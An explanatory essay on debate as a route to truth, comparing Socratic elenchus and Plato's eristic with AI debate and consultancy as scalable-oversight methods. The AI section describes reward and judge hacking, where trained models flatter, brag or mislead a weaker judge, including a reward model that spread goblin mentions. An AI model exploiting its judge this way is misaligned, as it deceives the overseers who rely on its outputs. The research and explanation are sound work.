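# Debate as a way of finding the truth: Socratic dialectic, disputation and AI debate

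## What does it mean to use argument to find out what is true?

In a debate, two speakers argue against each other before a judge, who decides which side or answer is right. Courts and parliaments rely on debate. Since Plato, who wrote in Athens in the fourth century BCE, philosophers have asked whether debate leads people to true conclusions or only helps the better speaker win. The question is hardest when the judge knows less than the speakers. Computer scientists took up this question in 2018, when they proposed that two AI systems argue before a judge weaker than either of them.

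Suppose a patient has a painful knee and a scan that shows torn cartilage. A surgeon recommends an operation, but a second specialist advises against it and prescribes three months of exercises. Both give reasons, and each knows what the other has told her. She can check a few of their statements herself, such as whether the knee hurts more on stairs. She cannot check most of the others, such as what the scan shows or whether a trial of the operation included patients like her. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophical study of laypeople who face rival experts, traces this problem back to Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman argues that hearing the experts' reasons does not remove the problem, because the layperson often cannot tell whether the premises are true or how strongly they support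 the conclusion. When one expert calls the support strong, the other will commonly dispute it.

### Four ways to arrange the conversation

What the patient can learn depends partly on who talks to whom. Suppose she sees only the surgeon. She may ask him as many questions as she likes, but nobody in the room knows enough to object to his answers. Researchers who study AI call this arrangement consultancy, and they use it as the usual comparison for debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it as a single model arguing for an answer and responding to a weaker judge's questions. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system behind chatbots.)

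A surgeon normally recommends what he believes in, but a consultant in an experiment may have to defend an answer it does not believe. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the experimenters told the consultant which answer to defend, and they ran consultancies for the wrong answer as well as the right one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that consultancy can look worse than it is when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse. So in any comparison, it matters whether the speakers chose their positions or were assigned them.

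Now put both specialists in the room and let the patient decide between them. This is debate. In the AI version, two models argue for opposing answers over a fixed number of rounds, and the judge reads the transcript and picks one. Each specialist now has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's case, and the patient hears objections that she could not have thought of. She still has to choose between statements that she cannot check, though, and neither specialist is going to help her by giving way. (Some computer scientists also use the word "debate" for a group of models that discuss a question and then take a majority vote. That procedure has no judge, and it is a different thing.)

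A third possibility needs only one specialist and a questioner. The patient brings a friend who has no opinions about knees and only asks the surgeon questions. The surgeon says that the tear will get worse unless he operates soon. When the friend asks about the waiting list, he says that a six-month delay will do no harm. Anyone can see without medical training that these two statements are hard to reconcile. The friend now knows that something in the surgeon's account is false or needs qualifying, but not which part. Lawyers use this method when they cross-examine a witness, and Socrates used it to refute people from their own admissions, a practice scholars call the elenchus.

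Finally, the two specialists might look for the answer together. They compare notes and find that they differ on one point, whether the pain comes from the tear or from arthritis that also shows on the scan. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call such a point the crux of a disagreement. In their procedure, two AI advisers search for the crux and, after each exchange, either keep their own answer or adopt the other's. This joint inquiry may settle the matter before the judge has to, whereas in debate as the paper defines it, neither speaker may switch, so the judge always faces a disagreement.

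The advisers may also agree on the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues distinguish three endings: both advisers hold the right answer, both hold the wrong one (an "agreement trap"), or they remain divided. In the trap, the patient is worse off than she would have been in a debate, because neither adviser still defends the right answer. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the advisers broadly follow their instructions and reason reliably, and they accept that a fundamentally dishonest adviser would endanger both debate and joint inquiry.

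### What a speaker may be trying to do

These arrangements determine who may speak and who decides, but not what each speaker is trying to achieve. A speaker may want to persuade, which means bringing the listener to a particular belief, or to win, which means beating an opponent by the standards of the contest. A speaker may also want to find out what is true, in which case losing the argument is a good result if the speaker was wrong. These aims often overlap, but it is possible to pursue or achieve one without the others. A doctor who knows the right treatment and wants a frightened patient to accept it is trying to persuade her, but has no opponent to beat and nothing left to find out. A student in a debating contest may win on points without changing anyone's mind.

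Much of the vocabulary for these aims comes from Athens. In the second half of the fifth century BCE, travelling teachers called sophists charged young men for instruction, above all in public speaking. An Athenian needed that skill to succeed in politics and to defend himself if sued. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* (2011), argument contests also had the status of a spectator sport, and Plato has the sophist Hippias say that he regularly competed in question and answer at the Olympic Games and had never lost.

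Socrates (469–399 BCE) questioned people in the public places of Athens about courage, reverence and how to live, and refused payment. He wrote nothing. The Athenians executed him on a charge of irreverence toward the gods when Plato was about twenty-five, and Plato later made him the main speaker in most of his dialogues. The playwright Aristophanes and the soldier and historian Xenophon also wrote about him, but philosophers who discuss Socrates' method usually mean Plato's Socrates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Socrates* warns that Plato may have shaped that character to suit his own purposes. The sophists' own writings are mostly lost, so much of what is known about them also comes from Plato, who took care to show that Socrates was not one of them.

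Plato used the word "eristic" for argument that seeks victory without regard for the truth. In his *Euthydemus*, two brothers use blatant fallacies to contradict whatever their opponent has said. Plato contrasted eristic with dialectic, argument by question and answer that aims to find out what is true. In his *Meno*, Socrates explains how he would treat two kinds of questioner. He would tell one of the "eristic and antagonistic sort" that he had given his answer, and that it was the questioner's job to refute it. He would mean to speak the truth to both, but with friends he would reply more mildly and build on premises that they were willing to accept.

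The patient would like to know which kind of speaker she is listening to, but she can't tell directly. Suppose the surgeon remarks that a trial cited by his colleague left out people of her age. If the remark is true, it helps to persuade her and scores a point against the colleague, but someone inquiring honestly would also need to mention it. To tell these aims apart, she would need to know whether the surgeon would mention a trial that told against him, or give way if his colleague had a good reply, and she can't learn this from what he has chosen to say.

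She can't rely on fluency either. Goldman allows that quick, smooth replies may suggest that a speaker has mastered the subject, but adds that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give such replies without knowing the subject. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, is more pessimistic and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. "Every time" is probably too strong, but fluency is a poor guide even if this happens only fairly often.

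In 423 BCE Aristophanes portrayed Socrates in *The Clouds* as the head of a school where young men learn to make the weaker argument defeat the stronger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists (Ancient Greek)* takes the play as evidence that the difference between Socrates and the sophists was far from clear to their contemporaries.

### Why the question matters for AI

AI developers are in the patient's position, because they train their models on judgements of the models' work. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, the answer receives a score called a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle repeats many times. If a mathematics problem has a known solution, a simple program can check the model's answer against it. There is no such answer key for a summary of a long document or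 a piece of open-ended research, so a judge has to read the answer and score it.

That judge may be a person or another AI model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) uses a model, as is usual in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The model votes eight times on each answer, and the reward is the share of votes in favour, so an answer that gets six of the eight votes earns 0.75.

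A score of this kind only stands in for what the developers want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives everyday examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing automatic tests stands in for working code. Where the score and the goal differ, training optimizes for the score. The result is called reward hacking, in which a trained system earns a higher score by exploiting errors in the scoring rather than by doing the task better.

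The MIRI report also describes a harmless instance that came to light in 2026, when several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced this to a scoring model meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. That model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. The models in training learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used their output to train further models.

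The problem is more serious with confidence than with goblins. If a judge tends to believe confident answers, training will produce confident answers, including false ones. Kenton and colleagues list flattery, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that tend to earn undeserved rewards. Researchers call it judge hacking when a system exploits its judge's errors. The system need not have anything like a wish to deceive, since training makes whatever the judge rewarded more frequent. This is one reason why the question about a speaker's aims does not apply neatly to models, though we can ask which behaviour a model's training rewarded.

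A model would have little to exploit in a judge that could reliably spot false answers, but the judge is often weaker than the model. Kenton and colleagues think it natural for developers to use one generation of model as the judge that trains the next. Jiang and colleagues observe that humans, too, can no longer simply check a model's output for correctness, now that models solve complex proofs and real software problems. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Julian Michael, a computer scientist then at New York University, asked, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?" Methods by which people or weaker models supervise more capable AI systems are called scalable oversight.

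The patient may be a "weaker" judge because nobody has shown her the scan, or because she could not read it even if she saw it. An adviser can fix the first problem by showing her the scan. The second is harder to fix, and Jiang and colleagues argue that experiments on judges who only lack information are a poor guide to it.

Debate is one proposal for scalable oversight, and a developer could use it in two ways. The simpler is to decide a question. Two trained models argue, a judge reads the exchange, and the developer takes the verdict as the answer without changing the models.

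The other use is to train the debaters. The judge's verdict becomes the reward, so debaters become more likely to argue in ways that convinced the judge and less likely to argue in ways that failed. In Kenton and colleagues' setup, a proposer offers a solution and a critic attacks it. Their rewards add up to one, so if six of the judge's eight votes go to the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

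A judge whose verdicts are used to train debaters has a harder job than one who only has to decide a question. A patient who consults two specialists once needs only to choose correctly that day. But if a town keeps paying whichever specialist sounds more convincing, its specialists will come to talk in whatever way convinces the town. Goldman cites a similar remark by the legal scholar Scott Brewer, that a speaker's manner is an especially untrustworthy guide where people pay well for it, and adds that this trade flourished in the days of the sophists. Training on verdicts also rewards manner if the judge responds to it. The hope is that training with an opponent also rewards the opponent for pointing out when manner is swaying the judge.

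*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) distinguishes using debate to help a judge decide from using it to train the debaters. In theory, debate is guaranteed to provide accurate supervision only after the debaters have trained on the weak judge's verdicts until further training no longer changes how they argue. The paper's experiments did not include this training. They measured how often the judge decided correctly, as a proxy for how useful the verdicts would be as a training signal.

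## How does Socratic questioning work, and how does it differ from arguing to win?

Socrates usually questioned one person at a time and compared that person's statements with each other, whereas a judge who hears two speakers has to weigh one case against the other. He did not need to know the subject to do this, and Plato often has him say that he doesn't know it.

### From a thesis to a contradiction

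The elenchus starts with a thesis, which the answerer states or accepts. The questioner then asks him to agree to further statements, which often look harmless and unrelated to the thesis. When the questioner has enough of them, he points out that they and the thesis cannot all be true. The answerer then has to choose what to give up.

In Plato's *Sophist* (trans. Harold North Fowler, 1921), a visitor from the Greek city of Elea describes people who question others in this way. They ask a man about something he believes he understands, collect his opinions, and compare them to show that they conflict. The visitor does not name Socrates, and scholars disagree about whether the description fits him, though Zaks argues that it does. The visitor adds that the opinions must contradict each other about the same things and in the same respect, so someone who calls a hill high compared with the valley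 and low compared with the Alps has not contradicted himself.

A compact example comes from Plato's *Protagoras*, in W. R. M. Lamb's translation of 1925. Socrates has brought a young friend to meet Protagoras, a celebrated sophist who promises that his pupils will improve every day. They discuss virtue. Protagoras holds that it has several parts, including wisdom, justice, courage, holiness and temperance (roughly, self-control and good sense), and that these differ from one another as the eye differs from the ear. That is his thesis. Socrates then asks a series of short questions, and Protagoras agrees to the following:

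1. Wisdom is the opposite of folly.
2. People who do not act rightly act foolishly, and acting foolishly is the opposite of acting temperately.
3. People act foolishly because of folly and temperately because of temperance, just as they act strongly because of strength.
4. If people do two things in opposite ways, then opposite qualities are at work in them.
5. Each thing has only one opposite. Beautiful has only ugly, good has only evil, and a shrill voice has only a deep one.

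Statements 2, 3 and 4 make temperance the opposite of folly. But Protagoras has already said that wisdom is the opposite of folly, so folly seems to have two opposites, and statement 5 allows it only one. The conflict comes down to three claims:

- One thing has only one opposite.
- Wisdom and temperance are both opposite to folly.
- Wisdom and temperance are different things.

If folly has only one opposite, and wisdom and temperance are both opposites of folly, then "wisdom" and "temperance" are two names for the same thing. This contradicts the last claim, so at least one of the three claims must be false.

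But any two of them can be true together, so Protagoras can resolve the contradiction by rejecting any one of the three. He can accept that wisdom and temperance are the same, in which case his thesis about the parts of virtue is wrong. Or he can keep the thesis and deny that everything has only one opposite. Socrates supported that claim with just three examples, and courage may be a counterexample, since cowardice and rashness both seem to be opposites of it.

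Or Protagoras can deny that wisdom and temperance are opposites of the same thing. The word "folly" might cover two different failings. A man who drinks a fourth cup of wine although he knows he will regret it lacks restraint, while a man who takes a bad bargain because he does not know what it involves lacks understanding. Temperance would then be the opposite of the first failing, and wisdom the opposite of the second.

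Socrates mentions only two of these choices. He asks whether they should reject the claim about opposites or the claim that wisdom differs from temperance, and he takes for granted that both virtues are opposite to folly. Protagoras admits the conflict "much against his will". Socrates then suggests that wisdom and temperance must be one thing, and moves on to his next argument. But the contradiction supports that choice no more than the other two. To choose, Protagoras would need to consider which claim he has the least reason to believe, and the argument doesn't show which one that is.

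### Choosing what to give up

In Plato's *Gorgias* (also in Lamb's 1925 translation), a bystander joins in to dispute this choice. Gorgias teaches rhetoric, the art of persuading courts and assemblies. He says that if a pupil uses it unjustly, people should blame the pupil rather than the teacher, just as they shouldn't banish a boxing trainer whose pupil hits his father. Socrates later asks whether a pupil must know what is just before he comes to Gorgias. Gorgias replies that anyone who doesn't know can learn it from him.

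Socrates now argues that a man who has learned building is a builder, and a man who has learned medicine is a doctor. In the same way, a man who has learned what is just is a just man, and a just man never wants to act unjustly. It follows that no pupil of Gorgias would misuse rhetoric, although Gorgias began by saying that some might.

Polus, a younger admirer of Gorgias, says that Gorgias claimed to teach justice because he was ashamed to admit that he didn't, since hardly anyone would deny knowing what is just. Polus would therefore withdraw that claim. A reader might instead reject the comparison with building, because people often know what justice requires and fail to do it. Socrates says that finding the truth will take a long discussion, and he offers to withdraw anything that Polus thinks they were wrong to accept.

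An elenchus may still do some good before anyone has made this choice. The visitor in Plato's *Sophist* compares it to a medical purge. He says that doctors believe food cannot help a body until they remove whatever obstructs it, and that teaching likewise cannot help a person who is sure he already knows. Questioning removes this confidence and leaves him thinking that he knows "only what he knows, and no more". It can do this by showing him that his beliefs cannot all be true, even if he doesn't find out which of them is false.

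The visitor also says that people who go through this become angry with themselves and gentle towards others. Plato's characters do not always react so well. In the argument that follows the contradiction about folly, Socrates finds Protagoras provoked, harassed and reluctant to answer.

### Refuting every answer

In Plato's *Euthydemus*, the brothers Euthydemus and Dionysodorus refute people for show. They taught fighting in armour and speaking in court before they took up argument, and they now claim to teach virtue quickly and better than anyone. Socrates remarks that they refute a statement "as readily if it be true as if it be false" (again in Lamb's translation). He asks them to persuade a boy named Cleinias that he should pursue wisdom.

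Euthydemus instead asks the boy, Cleinias, whether the people who learn are the wise or the ignorant. Dionysodorus whispers to Socrates that they will refute Cleinias whichever answer he gives. Cleinias says that the wise learn. Euthydemus gets him to agree that while he was learning things at school he did not yet know them, and was therefore ignorant. Euthydemus concludes that the ignorant learn, and the brothers' followers cheer. Before Cleinias has recovered, Dionysodorus asks which pupils learned the pieces that their schoolmaster dictated. Cleinias says that the wise ones did, which contradicts the conclusion Euthydemus has just drawn.

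The brothers then do the same with another question, whether people learn what they know or what they do not know. Cleinias says that they learn what they do not know. Euthydemus argues that Cleinias knows all his letters and a dictated piece consists of letters, so he learns what he knows. Dionysodorus at once argues the opposite, that people learn what they do not know, because to learn is to receive knowledge and nobody receives what he already has.

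Socrates sees that the boy is losing heart and explains the trick. The brothers are using the Greek verb *manthanein*, which can mean either gaining new knowledge or using knowledge one already has to follow what someone says or does. English speakers would usually call the second "understanding". A boy learns his letters in the first sense, and once he knows them he can follow a dictation, which is *manthanein* in the second sense.

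Once Socrates has separated the two meanings, the brothers' conclusions no longer conflict. Cleinias could have accepted both, because people who lack knowledge can acquire it and people who have it can understand things. These refutations do not meet the condition in the *Sophist*, because the opposed statements are not about the same thing. Socrates compares the brothers to people who pull a stool away from someone about to sit down. He says a man could master every trick of this kind and be "not a whit the wiser" about the matters in hand.

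The dialogue's most famous fallacy comes later, when Dionysodorus questions Ctesippus, a young man who admires Cleinias. Ctesippus agrees that he has a dog, and that the dog is the father of puppies. Dionysodorus argues that since the dog is a father and is Ctesippus's, it is Ctesippus's father, and Ctesippus is the brother of puppies. He then asks whether Ctesippus beats the dog. Ctesippus says he does, since he cannot beat Dionysodorus, and Dionysodorus accuses him of beating his own father.

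The word "your" is ambiguous here, since it refers to ownership in "your dog" but to descent in "your father". The inference looks acceptable because the same pattern works with many other words. If the dog is brown and is yours, then it is your brown dog. But a father is always the father of someone, and this dog is the father of the puppies. When Dionysodorus puts "your" in front of "father", he changes whose father the dog is supposed to be.

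This argument is easy to see as flawed because its conclusion is absurd. The argument about learning is harder to resist because both of its conclusions sound possible. And if "folly" has two meanings, Socrates' argument against Protagoras has a similar flaw. So even a serious person's argument may contain such mistakes.

Socrates treats Cleinias differently from the way the brothers do. After explaining their trick, he shows them the kind of conversation he had asked for. He begins by asking Cleinias whether everyone wants to prosper, and what good things a person needs for that. They list wealth, health, good birth, courage and wisdom, and then add good fortune. Socrates then says they have made fools of themselves, because wisdom already is good fortune and they have counted it twice.

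Socrates then asks whether good things help a person who doesn't use them. Cleinias agrees that a carpenter gets no benefit from tools and wood he never uses. He also agrees that a man must use his goods rightly, and that a carpenter needs knowledge to do this. A foolish man with money and power can do more damage than one without them. They conclude that wealth and health are not good in themselves, that wisdom is, and that everyone should try to become as wise as possible. Cleinias adds that he thinks wisdom can be taught, and Socrates thanks him for saving them a long inquiry.

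This argument has weak steps too. Socrates supports the claim that wisdom is good fortune by observing that wise pilots generally have better luck at sea than ignorant ones, but a wise pilot can still sail into an unforeseeable storm. Still, Cleinias can see how each step bears on what he should do with his life, and he could go back and question any of them. He learned nothing about learning from the brothers' questions except that the word can confuse him.

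### How Plato describes the difference

Plato contrasts dialectic with eristic in several dialogues, though not always by the same feature. In one part of the *Sophist*, the visitor from Elea defines the disputer by dividing up the ways in which people fight. He separates fighting with words from fighting with bodies, and then separates private argument by question and answer from long public speeches about what is just, like those made in court. Private arguments over business contracts follow no particular method, but some people argue skilfully about justice itself and other general subjects, and the visitor calls this disputation, or eristic. He says that people who waste their money on it are merely talkative, and concludes that those who make money from it are sophists.

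This definition includes nothing about truth or victory. It also fits much of what Socrates does, since he argues in private, by question and answer, about justice and similar subjects. He takes no pay, but that can hardly be the whole difference between dialectic and eristic, because someone could refuse payment and still care only about winning.

Just before he refutes Gorgias, Plato's Socrates says that people often take offence when someone who disagrees with them tells them they are wrong or unclear. They suppose that their critic is envious, wants to win, and has no interest in the subject. Some of these conversations become so abusive that the listeners are sorry they came. Socrates fears that Gorgias will take his next questions this way, so he asks whether Gorgias would be glad to have his mistakes corrected, and offers to drop the discussion if not.

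In Benjamin Jowett's translation of *The Republic*, Plato has Socrates warn that people can slip into eristic, or arguing to win, without meaning to. Many people think they are reasoning when they are "really disputing", he says, because they cannot define their terms and divide a subject into its kinds. Socrates fears that he and his friends have just done this. They had agreed that different natures should have different work, and were about to infer that women cannot do the same work as men. By that reasoning, he says, if bald men are cobblers then long-haired men should not be. The speakers had failed to ask which differences matter for which work. On this account, dialectic requires the ability to draw the right distinctions as well as good intentions.

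Later in the same work, Plato has Socrates say that young people should not learn dialectic too early. When they first discover how to refute others, they do it for amusement, "like puppy-dogs" that pull and tear at anyone who comes near. After winning and losing many arguments, they stop believing what they believed before. Their arguments may be good, but they don't use them to find anything out.

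The fullest account of how an honest questioner should behave comes from Plato's *Theaetetus* (translated by Fowler, 1921). Socrates imagines how Protagoras, who has died, would defend himself. This Protagoras complains that Socrates unfairly fails to separate "merely trying to make points" from real argument. He says that a man trying to score points may joke and trip up his opponent as much as he can. In a real argument, he must be in earnest and help the other person to his feet, pointing out only the mistakes that come from that person himself or from the company he has kept.

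The imagined Protagoras also predicts that people who have been through a fair conversation will blame themselves for their confusion and turn to philosophy, while those who have been through an unfair one will blame the questioner and come to hate philosophy. Plato gives this speech to a sophist and makes Socrates the target of the complaint.

### The rules, and what each one is for

Plato never collects the rules of dialectic in one place, but Socrates insists on several of them when a conversation is going badly.

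The rule that answers should be short causes the most trouble. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates asks whether good things are those that are useful to people. Protagoras replies with a speech about how different things are good for different creatures. Oil, he says, is bad for plants but good for human hair. The audience applauds, but Socrates says that he has a bad memory and asks for shorter answers. Alcibiades, a young Athenian who takes Socrates' side, says that Socrates is joking about his memory, and objects that long speeches let a speaker avoid giving reasons until most of the audience has forgotten the question.

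Short answers separate an argument into steps, and the answerer accepts or rejects each one. If a contradiction turns up later, everyone can go back over the steps and look for the mistake, which is much harder to do with a speech.

The rule has a drawback, however, because some true answers need qualifications. Gorgias says that some questions require long answers. Protagoras asks whether Socrates wants answers that are shorter than they should be, and Socrates says no. Protagoras then asks which of them should decide the right length, and Socrates does not answer directly.

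Euthydemus shows how a questioner can abuse the demand for short answers. He asks Socrates whether he always knows things by the same means, and Socrates says that he does, whenever he knows. Euthydemus objects to the extra words and makes him take out "whenever", though the answer was true only with that qualification. He then treats Socrates as having admitted that he always knows, and argues from this that Socrates knew everything before he was born. So a demand for short answers helps people find mistakes only if the answerer may still add the qualifications he needs.

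Another rule, the sincerity rule, says that the answerer must say what he believes. When Socrates asks whether justice is holy, Protagoras has doubts but offers to assume it, if Socrates likes. Socrates refuses. He does not want to test an "if you like", he says, but "you and me together". If Protagoras agrees to something he does not believe, a contradiction shows only that certain statements conflict, and he can walk away without changing his mind about anything. When he has said what he thinks, the contradiction is among his own beliefs. (Socrates relaxes this rule soon afterwards, when Protagoras would rather answer on behalf of other people.)

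The sincerity rule is hard to enforce, since only the answerer knows what he believes. Polus thinks Gorgias broke it out of shame. Answering sincerely also does not protect him from a dishonest questioner. Socrates told Cleinias to answer bravely and say what he thought, but the brothers still refuted him.

The questioner, in turn, has a duty to use premises that the answerer accepts. In the *Meno*, Socrates defines shape as the one thing that always accompanies colour, and Meno objects that someone might claim not to know what colour is. Socrates thinks his definition is true, but because Meno is a friend, he defines shape again using terms from geometry that Meno says he knows. Meno can then follow the reasoning himself without taking anything on Socrates' authority.

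The imagined Protagoras in Plato's *Theaetetus* gives another reason for this rule. Socrates had asked a boy whether someone can remember a thing without knowing it. The boy was frightened and said no, and Socrates used this answer to attack Protagoras' theory. Protagoras protests that he would have answered differently, and that only the boy has therefore lost the argument. An elenchus thus counts against a theory only if its defender would give the same answers. Even then, the questioner and the answerer may both accept a false premise.

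Socrates also asks both speakers to be ready to be refuted. He tells Gorgias that if he has said something untrue, he would be as glad to lose the argument as to win it. He thinks the loser gains more, because a false belief about the matters they are discussing is the worst thing a person can suffer from, and it is better to be rid of one's own than to rid somebody else of his. A speaker who agrees has no reason to hide a weak point or defend an answer he no longer believes.

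In Socratic questioning, people may take back their admissions. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates offers Polus this freedom if he keeps his speeches short. By contrast, Plato has Dionysodorus warn Socrates, who has said he wants Cleinias to become wise, that he may have to deny it later. Dionysodorus then argues that if Cleinias becomes wise, he will no longer be what he is now, so his friends must want him dead. The trick depends on the phrase "no longer be", which can mean to stop being ignorant or to stop existing. A questioner who wanted to find the truth would let Socrates clarify which he meant, while one who wanted to win would benefit from holding him to his exact words.

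Finally, the speakers should be willing to change roles. The questioner has a great advantage because he chooses what to ask and need not commit himself to anything. When Protagoras' claim about the parts of virtue first runs into difficulty, Socrates says that the claim is not his, since he was "only the questioner". If the speakers change places, each has to defend views of his own and learns how his questions feel to the person answering them.

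Socrates proposes such an exchange when the quarrel over long speeches is about to end the conversation. Hippias has suggested appointing an umpire, but Socrates objects. He offers to answer first, to show Protagoras how he thinks an answerer should behave, and then to go back to asking the questions.

Protagoras reluctantly agrees, and turns out to be good at asking questions. He asks Socrates about a poem by Simonides, and Socrates agrees that it is fine and that no poem can be fine if the poet contradicts himself. Protagoras then points out that Simonides first says it is hard to become good, and later criticises the sage Pittacus for saying it is hard to be good. The audience applauds, and Socrates says he felt as if a skilful boxer had hit him. When he has recovered, he replies that becoming good and being good are different, so Simonides has not contradicted himself.

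## Does the difference between dialectic and disputation hold up?

Protagoras uses Socrates' own method to refute him in their discussion of the poem. If both men can argue this way, Plato needs a reason other than method to call one a philosopher and the other a disputer.

The labels "dialectic" and "eristic" don't by themselves show that the two methods differ. *Dialectic And Eristic* (2014) cites the historian Theodor Gomperz, who observed that nobody ever called himself an eristic, because the word was always an insult. Nerczuk's *The Philosophical Basis of the Method of Antilogic* (2019) quotes the Plato scholar Richard Robinson, who thought that Plato tended to use "eristic" for whatever method he considered bad at the time, and "dialectic" for whatever method he considered best.

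If Robinson is right, the two words express little more than disapproval and approval. They mark a real difference only if some criterion separates dialectic from disputation. Plato's readers have looked for one in the speaker's motive, the method, the soundness of the arguments, and how the speaker responds to being refuted. The patient listening to two specialists needs a criterion that is correct and that she can apply.

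### The speaker's motive

In 1990 the philosopher Alexander Nehamas wrote that "Socrates did not differ from the sophists in method but in overall purpose" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). There are good reasons to accept this. Socrates and Euthydemus both demand short answers, but Socrates wants to find out where an argument goes wrong, while Euthydemus wants to stop his opponent from qualifying an admission. Plato even has a sophist make a similar distinction in the *Protagoras*. Prodicus, who specialised in fine differences between words, asks the speakers to dispute but not to wrangle. He says that friends dispute out of good feeling, while enemies wrangle.

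Speakers occasionally declare their motives. Protagoras tells Socrates that he has fought many contests of words and would have made no name for himself if he had argued as his opponents demanded. But most people who want to win have a reason to hide it, and a speaker who wants the truth can't prove that he does.

Socrates did not convince everyone that he argued to find the truth rather than to win. In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, the sophist Thrasymachus complains that Socrates refutes other people's answers to gain honour and offers none himself, because he knows that asking is easier than answering. In the *Gorgias*, the young aristocrat Callicles tells Socrates that he loves to win. Socrates denies it, but in the *Phaedo*, on the day of his death, he warns his friends that he may be arguing like an uneducated man who wants to get the better of others. His motives were probably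 mixed.

At the end of the *Euthydemus*, Socrates' friend Crito tells him about a man who had listened to his conversation with the two brothers. The man took it as a sample of philosophy and called it worthless. He also said that Crito would have been ashamed of Socrates for submitting to people who don't care what they say. Cayer (2026), in *Plato's Criticism of Socrates*, thinks the man had a point, since Socrates put young Cleinias at risk by going along with the brothers. Whether or not the criticism is fair, the man heard the whole conversation and still condemned philosophy along with eristic.

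Nehamas himself concluded that Plato eventually lost the right to separate philosophers from sophists by this criterion. He connected Socrates' purpose with Socrates' claim that he neither knew what virtue is nor could teach it, but Plato later had a doctrine of his own to teach. This was the theory of forms, which holds that justice and beauty exist apart from just and beautiful things.

### The method

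Wagemans (2003), in *Philosophical Rhetoric and Sophistical Dialectic*, concedes that eristic has the same structure and the same negative aim as the elenchus. He distinguishes them by two rules that apply in the elenchus but not in eristic. The answerer may ask what a question means, and he must say what he believes. An onlooker can check the first rule without knowing the subject. She can see that something is wrong when one of the brothers gets angry because Socrates has asked what he means.

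She can't check the second, and Socrates does not always keep it. After the argument about folly, he asks Protagoras whether a man can be temperate in acting unjustly. Protagoras says he would be ashamed to agree, though many people do. Socrates offers to argue against those people instead, and says he doesn't mind whether Protagoras gives his own opinion. He says his main aim is to test the argument, though doing so may also test both speakers.

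Benson (2009), in *Socratic Method*, tries to reconcile this remark with the rule. Protagoras taught that whatever a person believes is true for that person. Benson suggests that Protagoras can therefore hardly avoid accepting what the many believe, and that only shame stops him from admitting it. But Socrates does not mention this doctrine here, and he says plainly that the answers need not be Protagoras' own.

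G. B. Kerferd, in *The Sophistic Movement* (1981), gave a more general reason to doubt that method distinguishes dialectic from disputation. He separated eristic from antilogic, the technique of setting one argument against an opposed one or leading a person to contradict himself. Someone who uses antilogic starts from his opponent's position and establishes a contrary one, so that the opponent must accept both or abandon the first. Earlier scholars had often treated the two words as interchangeable, but as Nerczuk explains, Kerferd thought that Plato condemned only eristic. Antilogic in itself was "simply a technique, neither good nor bad", as quoted in El Murr's *Eristic, Antilogy and the Equal Disposition of Men and Women* (2020). The elenchus is one application of it. On this view, a listener cannot tell from the technique alone whether the speaker is a dialectician.

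El Murr agrees that antilogic and eristic are different concepts, but argues from the *Republic*'s discussion of men's and women's work that Plato thought they often coincide in practice.

Socrates uses antilogic on a larger scale in the *Meno*. Blyth points out in *Plato's Socrates, Sophistic Antithesis and Scepticism* that Socrates first argues that virtue can be taught, since it is a kind of knowledge, and then that it cannot, since nobody seems to be an expert teacher of it. Blyth also counts at least nine long speeches by Socrates in the *Protagoras*, where Socrates says he has no ability for them, and nineteen in the *Gorgias*. He concludes that Socrates differs from the sophists in preference and skill but uses the same kinds of speech. According to Scott (2002), in *Does Socrates Have a Method?*, Hayden Ausland compared Socrates with speakers in the Athenian courts and similarly found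 that Socrates differs from them more in his friendly manner and concern for the other person than in any form of argument.

A serious objection to the method comes from a friend of Socrates, Plato's brother Adeimantus. In the sixth book of the *Republic*, he says that nobody can contradict Socrates, but that his listeners feel each question leads them slightly astray because they have no practice in this kind of talk. The small errors add up to a large one, and the listeners end up stuck, like beginners blocked in by experts at a board game, yet they don't think this changes what is true. Adeimantus has noticed that short answers, which should make mistakes easier to find, can also make each mistake too small to see.

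So the patient can use rules of method to catch some offenders, such as a specialist who refuses to explain a question. But she can't infer that a specialist who follows the rules wants the truth, because someone who only wants to win can follow them too.

### The soundness of the arguments

Aristotle, who spent about twenty years in Plato's school, looked for the difference in the arguments themselves. In the second chapter of his *Sophistical Refutations* he sorts arguments by question and answer into four kinds:

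- Teaching arguments start from the principles of a subject, whether or not the learner already believes them.
- Dialectical arguments start from reputable opinions, which everyone accepts, or most people, or the wise, and reason to the contradiction of a thesis.
- Examining arguments start from what the answerer believes and what anyone who claimed to know the subject would have to know.
- Eristic arguments start from premises that only seem reputable, or reach a conclusion that only seems to follow.

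An old puzzle relies on a premise that only seems acceptable: you still have whatever you have not lost, and you have not lost any horns, so you have horns. The first statement is true only of things you once had. Aristotle thought that a little attention usually exposes such premises. The argument that a dog is your father, because he is a father and he is yours, fails in the other way, since its premises are true but the conclusion does not follow.

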